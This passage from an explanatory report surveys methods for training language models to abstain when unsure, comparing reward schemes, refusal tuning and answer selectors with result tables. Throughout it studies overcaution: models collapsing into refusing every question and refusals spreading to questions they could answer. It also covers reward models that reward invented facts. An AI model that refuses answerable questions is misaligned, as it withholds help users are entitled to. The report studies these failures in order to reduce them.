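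For GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, they trained using agreement among sampled answers instead of an answer key. If more than half of the answers matched, they trained the reward model to score answering above refusing, and otherwise the reverse. The trained model got 17.0 percent of the problems right and 40.4 percent wrong, which gives a break-even penalty of only 0.4. Agreement would also be a poor guide to prices, because a model may give the same outdated price every time.

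Before training, the model refused different kinds of arithmetic question at similar rates. Afterwards, it refused less often on addition, subtraction and small numbers, and much more often on multiplication and division. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a better understanding of difficulty. That is fair, but the difficulty of an arithmetic problem is visible in the question, so a model could produce much of this pattern by learning which categories it is bad at. The wording of a question about a product gives no such clue, so success at arithmetic is weak evidence that the method would separate products the model knows from those it doesn't.

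*R-Tuning*, an earlier method, uses only supervised fine-tuning. Researchers find training questions that the model cannot answer, replace the answers with "I don't know", and fine-tune the model on the result. Although they select the questions individually, the model may learn to abstain much more broadly. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied a version of R-Tuning to Llama 3.1 8B with factual questions. The model then abstained on 91.3 percent of GSM8K math problems and got 2.4 percent right, down from 83.0 percent before the training.

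The definition of "cannot answer" also matters. In this version, a question counted as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. Almost no yes-or-no question would meet that standard, because some guesses would be right. For questions about product features, a developer could instead count a question as known only if most answers are right.

### Three levels of reward

Reinforcement learning can instead score each answer directly. Wei and colleagues used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive values more probable and answers with negative values less probable.

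Suppose the model samples two answers about the D410, a hedge and the invented 24-hour timer. With a two-level reward, a correct answer scores +1 and anything else −1. Both answers score −1, which is also the group's average, so the model learns nothing from the pair. With a *ternary reward*, a correct answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The hedge now scores 0 and the average is −0.5, so training makes the hedge more probable and the invented answer, which scores below average, less probable.

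The same reward discourages abstention when the model can do better. If a group contains two correct answers and one hedge, the average reward is 2/3 and the hedge scores below it. The other answers in the group therefore determine whether training encourages or discourages abstaining, so nobody has to decide in advance which questions the model knows.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other sets. The results for answers from memory, the closest match to the dishwasher case, are averaged here over the four sets. The untrained model got 32.1 percent right and 53.1 percent wrong. With the two-level reward, it got 36.7 percent right and 63.3 percent wrong, and never abstained. With the three-level reward, it got 31.0 percent right and 20.5 percent wrong. Compared with the untrained model, training with the three-level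 reward replaced more than half of the errors with abstentions, while accuracy fell by about one point.

On these averages, the trained model broke even at a penalty of about 1.5. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps, it got 8.2 percent right and 16.0 percent wrong, so it would have scored higher by declining every question, even at λ = 1. Results improved when the model could read retrieved documents. On CRAG, correct answers rose from 48.8 to 56.6 percent and wrong ones fell from 43.5 to 19.4 percent. Language models judged all of these answers, but the comparison with other methods held under three different judges.

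### How training can collapse into constant abstention

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that the ternary reward can lead a model to abstain on every question. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. Early in training, abstentions rose quickly and correct answers fell. With small batches of 64 questions, the model soon stopped answering altogether. All the responses in each group then scored the same, so the model had nothing left to learn from.

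They traced this to the groups of replies the model produces at the start of training. Most groups that mixed abstentions with other replies contained no correct answer. In such a group, abstaining always scores above the group's average, so most of the early training signal about abstention favors abstaining.

The untrained model got 38.7 percent of the questions right and 55.3 percent wrong, so at λ = 1 it scored about −17 points per 100 questions. Abstaining on every question would immediately raise that to 0. Answering only the questions it was likely to get right would raise it further, but learning to identify them takes longer, and a model that has stopped answering can no longer learn to do so.

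The KARL method bases the reward on the group of responses sampled for the same question. If at least one response is correct, correct answers score +1, and both wrong answers and abstentions score −1. If none is correct, abstentions score +1 and wrong answers −1. Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use this reward. The other half use a two-level reward that gives abstentions and wrong answers the same score, so groups without a correct answer cannot push the model towards abstaining. In the second stage, all questions use the group-based reward.

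The mixture in the first stage is necessary. When Gao and colleagues used only the two-level reward in that stage, the model stopped abstaining altogether. It did not start again in the second stage, because there were no abstentions to reward.

The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions. The last two columns show scores calculated from their percentages using the penalties from the worked comparison. Declining every question would score 0 in both.

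| Training | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | Score per 100 at λ = 1 | Score per 100 at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a prompt that allows abstaining | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 | 6.4 | −30.4 |
| RLKF | 28.7 | 30.7 | 40.6 | −11.9 | −93.1 |
| Two-level reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 23.4 | 0.4 |
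| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 | −7.4 |

The RLKF here used direct preference optimization (DPO) in place of the original algorithm, so its result may not reflect the original method.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KARL has the best balance, based on a reliability score from Xu and colleagues that penalises heavy abstention. With an explicit penalty λ for errors, the best method depends on λ. KARL beats the ternary reward on this test only when λ is below 1.5. For their other model, Qwen2.5 7B, the ternary reward scores higher even at λ = 1, with 11.9 percent right and 5.1 percent wrong against KARL's 26.3 percent right and 24.2 percent wrong. At λ = 3, nothing in the table is clearly better than declining every question, although none of these models was trained with a penalty that high.

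KARL's reward also encourages answering at low confidence. Suppose the model samples eight replies, and seven are attempts that each have a 20 percent chance of being right. If the eighth is an abstention, it scores +1 only when all seven attempts are wrong, which happens 21 percent of the time. Its expected score is about −0.58, compared with −0.6 for another attempt. Answering and abstaining therefore score nearly the same at 20 percent confidence, far below the 75 percent that λ = 3 requires. The effect is stronger for yes-or-no questions. If the model guesses whether the D410 has a timer, at least one of the seven guesses is almost certain to be right, and the reward then penalises abstaining.

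Collapse, where the model declines every question in a category, is sometimes the right outcome. If the model's chance of being right is below the threshold on nearly every question, declining them all is the best policy available, and training with a ternary reward can produce that rule without the developer specifying it. On NaturalQuestions collapse was a fault, because other training runs on the same questions ended with useful scores. A developer who sees a model stop answering a category should therefore check whether an earlier version could pick out any questions that it answered well.

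### Setting the penalty

A developer has to set the training scores according to how harmful a wrong answer would be. Wei and colleagues tried three rewards for abstaining, with correct answers scored +1 and wrong ones −1. Under these rewards, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 25, 50 or 75 percent. The table shows the results for Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents.

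| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | Score per 100 at λ = 1 | Score per 100 at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 15.4 | 26.9 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 33.7 | 15.8 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

The paper recommends a reward of 0, which is best by the paper's measure because that measure uses λ = 1. At λ = 3, only the model trained for a 75 percent threshold beats declining every question, by about three points per 100 questions.

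Smaller models can respond much more abruptly. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite 3.3 2B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance examinations. The model answered "I don't know" 7 percent of the time when the reward for doing so was −0.25, 78 percent when it was 0, and every time when it was 0.3. The thresholds for these rewards are 37.5, 50 and 65 percent, and the untrained model's accuracy was 46.8 percent. A model with similar confidence on most questions would behave like this, answering nearly everything until the threshold passes its average accuracy and then almost nothing. Qwen3 4B, which was right 67.5 percent of the time before training, changed more gradually and abstained on 41 percent of questions at the highest reward. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the change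 in Granite is far too large to be chance.

Granite initially almost never said "I don't know" on open-ended mathematics problems, and reinforcement learning alone did not change this. It began abstaining only after training on supervised examples, which fits Goldberg's advice to provide some first. Abstaining did not improve results by the experiment's own scoring. The model that never abstained got 66 percent right and 34 percent wrong. With supervised examples that had "I don't know" on a random 30 percent of questions, and a lower reward for abstaining, the model got 35 percent right and 26 percent wrong.

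Results are much better on puzzles and mathematics with checkable answers. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) train a separate model for each value of λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. They call this method *Reinforced Hesitation*. On logic puzzles, a model trained with no penalty was wrong about 15 percent of the time. With penalties from 1 to 5, errors fell below 2 percent, and the models abstained on 60 to 95 percent of hard puzzles but on few easy ones. With λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97 percent early in training, then fell back to about 10 percent. With λ = 20, the model abstained on everything and did not recover.

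On harder competition-style mathematics, a model trained with λ = 10 abstained on about a third of the problems and was right on 95.8 percent of those it answered. This would score better than declining every problem at any penalty for a wrong answer up to about 23. For factual questions, the equivalent limit is mostly between 1 and 3. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can work through a mathematics problem and notice when its steps go wrong, but has no comparable steps to check when it recalls a fact, such as whether a dishwasher has a timer.

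Wrong answers from a general assistant vary widely in how much harm they do, so a single penalty will suit only some questions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one mathematics model with the penalty stated in its prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A developer could instead set the penalty by category during training, for example with a higher λ for medicine doses than for delay timers. The model would still judge each question, but the category would determine how sure it had to be before answering. None of these studies tests that design.

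*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts how strongly training pushes the model to abstain according to the difficulty of each question, measured by the share of correct answers in a group of attempts. The push is stronger when one in four attempts is correct, for example, and weaker when three in four are. The balance point remains at one half, so the method doesn't help a developer who needs a stricter threshold. It balanced proper and needless abstentions better than the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 test sets. That advantage may be chance, since the result is close to an even split and comes from one training run.

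### A separate check on each answer

All of these methods change the model that writes the answers. A developer can also leave that model unchanged and train a second component to decide which answers users see. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with the same model, Qwen3 14B.

They express the penalty as a required confidence τ. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong answer −τ and an abstention 0, which gives the same incentives as a penalty of λ = τ/(1 − τ). Their main tests used τ = 0.65 and τ = 0.85, or λ of about 1.9 and 5.7.

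The simplest check used P(True), the probability that the original model assigns to its own answer being correct. The researchers calibrated this probability on 500 trivia questions and released an answer only if the calibrated value was above τ. The second check used a trained *selector*. The researchers generated four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and marked them right or wrong. They used these 8,000 examples to train a small set of added parameters to predict whether an answer was correct, then calibrated the predictions in the same way.

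Four reinforcement learning variants were each trained three times, with different random seeds. They differed in how many answers the algorithm compared at once, how many thresholds were used in training for each question, and whether the reward followed the threshold in the prompt. The table gives the main results, averaged over the two values of τ, and includes the variant with the highest trivia score.

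| Method | Trivia: answered (%) | Trivia: errors among answers (%) | Trivia: score per 100 | NQ-Open: answered (%) | NQ-Open: errors among answers (%) | NQ-Open: score per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4 | 42.9 | −14.12 | 57.1 | 74.1 | −27.86 |
| Reinforcement learning, best variant | 27.6 | 22.1 | 0.91 | 10.0 | 48.5 | −2.25 |
| P(True), calibrated | 20.2 | 23.0 | 2.42 | 10.7 | 63.6 | −3.08 |
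| Trained selector | 30.9 | 14.5 | 4.25 | 9.5 | 43.0 | −1.20 |
| Always abstain | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

On trivia, the selector let through about 50% more answers than the calibrated P(True), with fewer errors among them. The gain appeared with all three random seeds. Terven and colleagues also used the same 8,000 labels to fit a simple formula that could only rescale P(True), and this produced no gain. The selector must therefore have learned something about which answers to trust that the original score doesn't capture.

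None of the three changes to reinforcement learning gave a consistent gain. Making the reward follow the stated threshold helped with two seeds and hurt with the third, and the uncertainty ranges for all three comparisons include zero. All four variants scored far better than the original model with the threshold in its prompt, so reinforcement learning did teach the model to abstain. But none scored as well on trivia as calibrated P(True), which requires no change to the model.

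The reinforcement learning used only 504 questions per run, with no supervised examples of abstention beforehand, which may have weakened its effect. If every sampled reply in a group is an attempt, a stricter threshold lowers all their scores by the same amount, and the comparison within the group cancels the change. The model learns from the threshold only when a group also contains abstentions. Wei and colleagues used different data and grading, so their better results do not contradict these.

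On NQ-Open, a version of NaturalQuestions, every method that answered any questions scored lower than abstaining on every question. The selector chose better answers than P(True) and ranked answers reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.787, but its probabilities were too high because its training and calibration had used only trivia. At τ = 0.65, only 54 percent of the answers it released were correct.

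Some of that shortfall is due to the marking. The automatic grader accepted only answers that matched a reference list. A person reviewed 150 replies, with labels proposed by ChatGPT, and found that 40 the grader had marked wrong were right. Correcting these raised the selector's score on NQ-Open to −0.40 per 100 questions, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The selector may therefore be no worse than always abstaining, but there is no evidence that it is better.

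### Choosing a rule for product questions

The NQ-Open result suggests that a self-check developed for another subject may be unreliable for a dishwasher assistant. The developer would need product questions with verified answers to calibrate the self-check, and probably to train it, but would already have many of these from measuring the model's error rate. One practical advantage of a selector over reinforcement learning is that the developer could change the threshold for one category without retraining the model. However, a selector adds a step after every answer, and it would need to judge each fact separately when a reply contains several.

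The category rule and a selector can also work together. The assistant would draft an answer about the D410, release it if the selector's estimate was above the threshold for product features, and otherwise give the default hedge. If the selector were good enough, this would withhold fewer correct answers than always giving the hedge.

Showing that the selector is good enough takes a fair amount of testing. Suppose it passes 100 of 500 test questions and the model answers 80 of them correctly. At λ = 3, accuracy has to be above 75 percent, but the margin of error on 80 percent is about 8 points either way, so the true accuracy could be below the threshold. The developer would need about 250 passed answers to narrow the margin to 5 points. Declining the whole category takes less evidence when the model is very weak. If it gets 30 of 100 questions right, its accuracy on the category is clearly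 below the threshold, though its accuracy on some groups of questions within the category may still be above it.

Developers can also reward what the hedge says, whichever rule triggers it. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a small model on questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, such as a mathematics problem with an undefined variable. The model received a reward of 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if it correctly explained what was missing. A developer could similarly give part of the reward for declining to confirm the timer and the rest for naming the right place to look.

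The rest of their reward would be harmful here. On questions that have an answer, abstaining scores −1 and a wrong answer scores 0, so guessing is better than abstaining. The question about the D410's timer is one of these, because the manufacturer knows the answer even if the model can't give it.

Prices are the clearest case for a category rule. A selector that receives only the question and the proposed answer cannot detect that a price changed last month. If the developer grades the selector's training examples against current prices, the selector may learn that prices recalled from training are usually wrong, whatever the product. It would then reject nearly all of them, in effect applying the category rule.

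## How far does a trained refusal spread beyond its category?

Training a model to hedge about dishwasher features changes parameters the model also uses for other questions, so it can start hedging on those too. This is useful if the model starts to hedge about washing machines it knows nothing about, and harmful if it stops explaining how to clean a filter. Experiments have found both kinds of spread, mostly after supervised fine-tuning and seldom after RLHF.

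### About thirty examples

In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman said that early versions of ChatGPT claimed abilities they lacked. The model would say that it had sent an email, for instance, or act as if it could call an Uber. Schulman's team added examples in which the assistant explained that it could not do such things. He recalled "something like 30 examples", mixed in with all the other training data. The model then also said that it lacked many abilities the examples didn't cover.

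This is Schulman's recollection, not a published experiment, and he was unsure of the number and gave no error rates from before or after the change. The case also concerns abilities rather than facts. The early ChatGPT could only write text, so one general rule gave the right reply about emails, taxis and anything similar. No such rule works for dishwasher specifications, because a model has learned some and not others. Thirty examples may therefore achieve much less when a model's knowledge is patchy.

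### What models do with unfamiliar questions

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested a more general account of what spreads. They call a question *unfamiliar* if it needs knowledge the model did not gain in pretraining. They hypothesize that a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions drift towards the answers it saw for such questions during fine-tuning.

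When a training question is familiar, the pretrained model already links it to the right answer, and fine-tuning can use that link. An unfamiliar question has no such link. But the model can still reduce its training error by learning what kind of answer unfamiliar questions usually get. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as the distribution of answers P(y) that minimises

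Σ L(P(y), sᵢ)

The sum covers only the unfamiliar training examples. L is the training loss, and sᵢ is the target for example i, which is a model answer in supervised fine-tuning and a reward function in reinforcement learning. P(y), the model's blind guess, does not depend on the question. It matches whatever contractors wrote for machines unfamiliar to the model, whether confident specifications or hedges.

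The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. To measure how unfamiliar a trivia question was, they had the pretrained model answer it 12 times and counted the wrong answers. For MMLU, they measured unfamiliarity by how little probability the model gave to the correct letter. They then changed the training targets for unfamiliar questions and kept everything else about the training the same.

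One model was trained on a version of the MMLU data in which the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were evenly divided among A, B, C and D. A second was trained on a version in which half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities evened out across the four letters, while the second model's approached half B and half C. Nothing in an unfamiliar question makes B or C more likely to be correct, so the second model's preference for those letters must have come from its training data.

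For trivia, Kang and colleagues compared three sets of training answers:

- With correct answers to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions only, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers assigned to questions at random, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

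The random version shows that a model learns to decline the right questions only if the refusals in its training data are for questions it cannot answer, no matter how many refusals there are.

Reinforcement learning gave similar results. Kang and colleagues scored a correct answer +2 and a wrong one −3, and gave abstaining either −3 or 0. By the threshold formula for ordinary RLHF, a model should answer at any confidence when abstaining scores −3, but only above 60 percent confidence when it scores 0. A random guess among four options averages −1.75, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more when abstaining scored −3 and abstained more when it scored 0. In a revised version of the paper, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) found the same patterns on trivia with another model, Mistral 7B.

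The test questions in these experiments came from the same source as the training questions, so the results show that the trained behavior spreads to new unfamiliar questions of the same type, but not that hedges about dishwashers would spread to medicine. Kang and colleagues also point out that their account describes entirely unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar. A question about a rarely mentioned timer on a best-selling dishwasher is partly familiar in this way.

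### Reward models that guess low

A reward model may also have to score answers it lacks the knowledge to judge. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to score correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. The models gave high scores to unfamiliar test answers, both right and wrong, when all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, and low scores when all those examples were wrong.

The researchers argue that scores that are too high do more harm. If a reward model wrongly accepts an invented fact, reinforcement learning teaches the language model to invent more. If it wrongly rejects a true fact, the language model learns to leave out a detail. They therefore designed *conservative reward models*, which give low scores when they lack the knowledge to judge. The method has four steps:

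1. Fine-tune the pretrained model to do the task.
2. Have it write answers to a set of prompts.
3. Check the answers against a reliable source and score them.
4. Train the reward model on these scores, starting from the same pretrained model.

The model that writes the answers and the reward model that scores them have the same gaps in their knowledge. When the first model writes about something unfamiliar, it mostly gets the facts wrong, so the reward model is trained mostly on low scores for unfamiliar material. A reward model trained on another model's answers lacks this protection, since many of those answers may contain true facts that it cannot verify.

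Kang and colleagues tested this on short biographies and on plot summaries of books and films. They trained the standard reward model on GPT-3.5's answers and the conservative one on Llama 2 7B's answers to the same prompts. They scored the answers with FActScore, an automatic fact-checker, adding 2 points for each true fact and subtracting 3 for each false one. The table shows the average share of facts in the final models' answers that were true.

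| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, training with the conservative reward model sharply reduced the number of false facts in the language model's answers, while the number of true facts stayed the same or rose. Answers on unfamiliar subjects became vaguer. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model described a yellow dog and his owner, a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model described it as a series of short films with puppets, though the checker rejected "short films" as an error. The same checker supplied the training scores and the final results, so some of the gain over supervised training may reflect the checker's quirks.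 This matters less for the comparison between the two reward models, because both learned from the checker's scores.

For the dishwasher default, this is a reason to have raters compare replies from the model being trained. If the replies came from a stronger model that can give correct specifications for many machines, and raters rewarded the correct ones, the reward model might learn to give high scores to any specification it cannot check. The category rule avoids this for dishwashers, because raters mark down every specification the model gives from memory. But by the same reasoning, the reward model might then give low scores to unfamiliar details on other subjects too. This is an inference from the experiments, which did not include a category rule.

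### Measuring unwanted caution

A developer needs to know how many correct answers are lost when refusals spread. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, proposed two scores that compare a model's answers before and after training:

- The *prudence score* covers questions that the model failed to answer correctly both before and after training. It is the percentage of these that the trained model declines.
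- The *over-conservativeness score* covers questions that the model answered correctly before training. It is the percentage of these that the trained model declines.

A good result is high prudence and low over-conservativeness. Yang and colleagues also calculate an honesty score, the average of the prudence score and 100 minus the over-conservativeness score. A model that never declines and one that always declines both score 50, so the two separate scores are more informative.

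*Alignment for Honesty* fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 13B on 8,000 trivia questions, each of which the model had first answered ten times. Its *Absolute* method counts a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is right, and trains the model to apologise and decline to answer the rest. *Confidence-Verb* also trains the model to say how sure it is when it answers a known question. *Multisample* uses all ten answers as separate training examples but replaces the wrong ones with refusals, so a question the model got right nine times out of ten gives nine answers and one refusal.

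The researchers tested the models on three other sets of questions. Non-AmbigQA contains clear questions from NQ-Open. PUQA has 1,000 questions about scientific literature from 2023, which the model could not have known, and PKQA has 1,000 questions that the model could very probably answer. In the table, the first number in each pair is prudence and the second is over-conservativeness.

| Method | Trivia | Non-AmbigQA | PUQA (prudence only) | PKQA (over-conservativeness only) |
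|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows refusal, no training | 33.8 / 12.5 | 19.8 / 5.0 | 28.9 | 1.5 |
| Absolute | 47.7 / 9.9 | 31.0 / 9.8 | 34.2 | 8.0 |
| Confidence-Verb | 58.9 / 10.7 | 51.1 / 13.6 | 79.9 | 3.6 |
| Multisample | 67.7 / 15.9 | 64.7 / 24.4 | 86.2 | 9.4 |

Refusals learned from trivia spread to other kinds of question, mostly ones the model should decline. The Multisample model declined 86.2 percent of the questions in PUQA, which are about new research, and only 9.4 percent of the questions it should have been able to answer. However, PUQA contains no questions about well-known papers, so a model that declined every question about scientific literature would score 100 on it. This result alone therefore doesn't show that the model declined questions because it couldn't answer them.

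Non-AmbigQA is a better test because it mixes questions the model can and cannot answer. Multisample's over-conservativeness was about 50% higher there than on trivia. The number of lost answers hardly changed, however, because the original model knew fewer of the answers on Non-AmbigQA. It lost about 117 answers per 1,000 questions on trivia and 121 on Non-AmbigQA. It therefore helps to look at both the rate and the count.

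A trained habit of guessing can spread too. For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained a model on the correct answers to all 8,000 questions, including the roughly one-quarter it could hardly have known. Its accuracy on PKQA fell from 100 to 87.7 percent, while the models trained to decline stayed at 95.9 percent or above. This fits Schulman's argument that teaching a model to state facts it doesn't know makes it invent more.

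The refusals did not noticeably spread to other kinds of request, such as summaries and creative writing. On these, GPT-4 rated the original model's helpfulness 8.62 out of 10, compared with 8.61 after Confidence-Verb training and 8.56 after Multisample training.

### Two causes of over-refusal

Other experiments found larger losses. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied *refusal-aware instruction tuning* in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*. This is their name for methods such as R-Tuning, which replace the answers to questions the model got wrong with "I don't know". They cite an earlier study in which this training cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.05 to 28.57 percent, and they attribute the drop to two kinds of conflict in the training data.

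*Static conflict* arises when the model represents two questions in nearly the same way but the training data treats them differently. Suppose the model correctly answers that the Calder D410 has a delay timer but gets the same question wrong for the D412. Training then rewards answering the first question and declining the second, and the model may end up declining both. To measure static conflict, Zhu and colleagues calculated the share of declined training questions that had a very close neighbour among the answered ones. They found substantial overlap across several models and datasets.

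*Dynamic conflict* arises because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. A question the model failed beforehand may become answerable during training, but the training data still pairs that question with a refusal. To test for this, the researchers ran a trial round of fine-tuning on questions the model already answered correctly and confidently. The probability the model gave to the right letter rose for 69 percent of the MMLU questions where it had been below one-half, though not necessarily by enough to make the answer correct. In similar trials on TriviaQA, which requires a written answer, the share of correct answers rose for only 12 to 23 percent of such questions. This second cause may therefore matter less for questions that need a written answer, such as "How long can the D410 delay its start?"

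To remedy this, *CRaFT* drops the questions that the model failed at first but answered better in the trial round. It teaches the model to decline the remaining failed questions that the model is least certain about. Of the questions the model can answer, it keeps those the model is most certain about. It measures certainty on open-ended questions by how similar ten sampled answers are to one another.

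One set of models was trained on MMLU and another on TriviaQA. To see whether the refusals carried over, the first set was tested on ARC-c, a collection of multiple-choice questions, and the second on NaturalQuestions. The table shows the percentages of questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and incorrectly. The model declined nearly all the rest.

| Training | MMLU | ARC-c | TriviaQA | NaturalQuestions |
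|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 / 33.1 | 80.6 / 19.5 | 66.8 / 33.2 | 40.3 / 59.7 |
| None, with a prompt that allows refusal | 50.0 / 17.0 | 65.3 / 14.4 | 53.9 / 20.8 | 31.1 / 38.6 |
| Ordinary refusal tuning | 63.9 / 21.6 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 17.2 / 25.6 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 | 74.1 / 12.7 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

CRaFT usually made models decline more, although Zhu and colleagues present it as a cure for over-refusal. On MMLU, ordinary refusal tuning lowered Llama 3's correct answers by about 3 points, and CRaFT lowered them by 13.5. Across two models and four test sets, CRaFT gave more correct answers than ordinary refusal tuning in only one case out of eight. However, it removed many more wrong answers. Whether that makes up for the lost correct answers depends on λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. On MMLU at λ = 1, CRaFT scores 43.7 points per 100 questions and ordinary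 refusal tuning scores 42.3. At λ = 3, CRaFT scores 24.5 and ordinary refusal tuning scores −0.9.

The researchers' own measure, the *Truthful Helpfulness Score*, amounts to the same kind of score with λ set to the original model's break-even penalty. It therefore penalises errors more heavily on test sets where the original model did better. For Llama 3, λ is about 2 on MMLU and 0.7 on NaturalQuestions, so scores on different test sets are not comparable.

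CRaFT also tends to leave out questions that the model gets wrong the same way every time, such as those it answers with an outdated price, because it selects the failures the model is least certain about.

### From one subject to another

A trained habit of declining can spread to a new dataset without the ability to choose which questions to decline. After CRaFT training on TriviaQA, Llama 3 got 80 percent of the questions it still answered there right, up from 67 percent before training. On NaturalQuestions, it declined more than half of the questions but got only 41 percent of the rest right, about the same as before. The prompt alone did better, at 45 percent.

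The model may have refused questions regardless of whether it would have answered them correctly, or it may have chosen sensibly which to refuse while the training damaged its knowledge. The second explanation has some support, because training on the same kind of trivia without any added refusals reduced Llama 3's correct answers on NaturalQuestions to 21.0 percent. Results also differ between models. With Llama 2 7B, CRaFT raised accuracy among the answers given on NaturalQuestions from 29 to 41 percent. Yang and colleagues' models, which also chose fairly well which new questions to refuse, were from the Llama 2 family.

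*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which traces abstention to individual training examples, cites earlier findings that abstention learned through instruction tuning transfers poorly across domains and that fine-tuning can erode it. A developer who adds a dishwasher default should therefore retest it after any further training.

Refusals can also spread from one reason for declining to another. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) used two small models, mainly Qwen3-4B, to compare abstention on ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge and harmful requests. For each reason, they wrote pairs of questions that differed only in the relevant phrase, such as a real or an invented novel, and measured the difference in the model's internal activity. These differences partly overlapped across the three reasons. The model originally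 replied that it didn't recall a fictional film character, but when they weakened the signal for harm refusals, it invented an actress for the part.

Earlier work also suggested that 11 kinds of refusal share a core. If training acts on that core, teaching a model to hedge about dishwashers could make harm refusals more common, and efforts to reduce needless hedging could weaken those refusals. This is an inference, because Itai and colleagues changed the models' activity directly and did not train them.

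### New wordings and other languages

A user may ask about the delay timer without naming it, for example by asking "Can I set the D410 to start at night?" If the training questions all begin with "Does the", the model may have learned to hedge in response to those words and may make up an answer to this question. The developer can check by having people reword each test question in several ways and comparing how often the model hedges on each version.

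*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) provides related evidence from harm refusals. It tested small models on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal. Adding a prefix about a supreme court made Llama 3.1 8B refuse far more often. Its refusal rate on prompts about violence rose from 15 to 40 percent in French and from 13 to 54 percent in German. Qwen 3 refused almost nothing with or without the prefix. The prefix had a strong effect on Apertus in French but a much weaker one in German. Context that does not change the request can trigger refusals, and the effect can differ between languages in the same model. These results do not show whether hedges for lack of knowledge are equally sensitive.

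Schulman was more optimistic about transfer across languages. He told Patel that a model fine-tuned only on English data also behaves well in Spanish, though it sometimes replies in the wrong language. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. It studied internal signals of how familiar a model is with a person or thing, using questions in Polish and English, and the language seemed to make little difference to the signals.

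But the models used this signal very differently. Gemma-4 declined 52 to 64 percent of questions about real people, depending on whether the people were athletes, writers or musicians. PLLuM, a model adapted to Polish by further pretraining, never abstained in 1,600 answers, although the signal was present. If a trained hedge depends on familiarity, it could therefore work in several languages after training in one, but it might not if it depends on English phrases. This is also an inference, because the study did not train models to abstain.

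### Ignorance or a brand name?

Whether spread is useful probably depends on which feature of the training questions predicts the hedge. Suppose every hedged example names the brand Calder and no answered example does. The model can fit the data perfectly by hedging whenever "Calder" appears, without using any information about whether it can answer correctly. If the hedged examples cover many brands but only dishwashers, it can hedge on every question about dishwashers. If they cover many subjects and match the questions the model gets wrong, the best predictor is its inability to answer correctly.

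The table shows how a model that had learned each of these lessons would respond to new questions. Norvik is another fictitious brand, and "answer" means that the model has the correct information. The entries are predictions from the reasoning above, not experimental results.

| New question | Learned the brand name | Learned the topic | Learned its own ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer on an obscure Calder dishwasher | Hedge | Hedge | Hedge |
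| Well-known history of the Calder company | Needless hedge | Answer | Answer |
| Timer on a famous Norvik dishwasher | Answer | Needless hedge | Answer |
| Timer on an obscure Norvik dishwasher | Invention | Hedge | Hedge |
| Birthplace of an obscure novelist | Invention | Invention | Hedge |

A developer can use questions like these to find out what a model has learned. If the model makes up details about Norvik machines, for example, the hedged examples probably need to cover more brands. If it hedges needlessly about Calder's history, the training data probably needs more contrast questions that name the brand.

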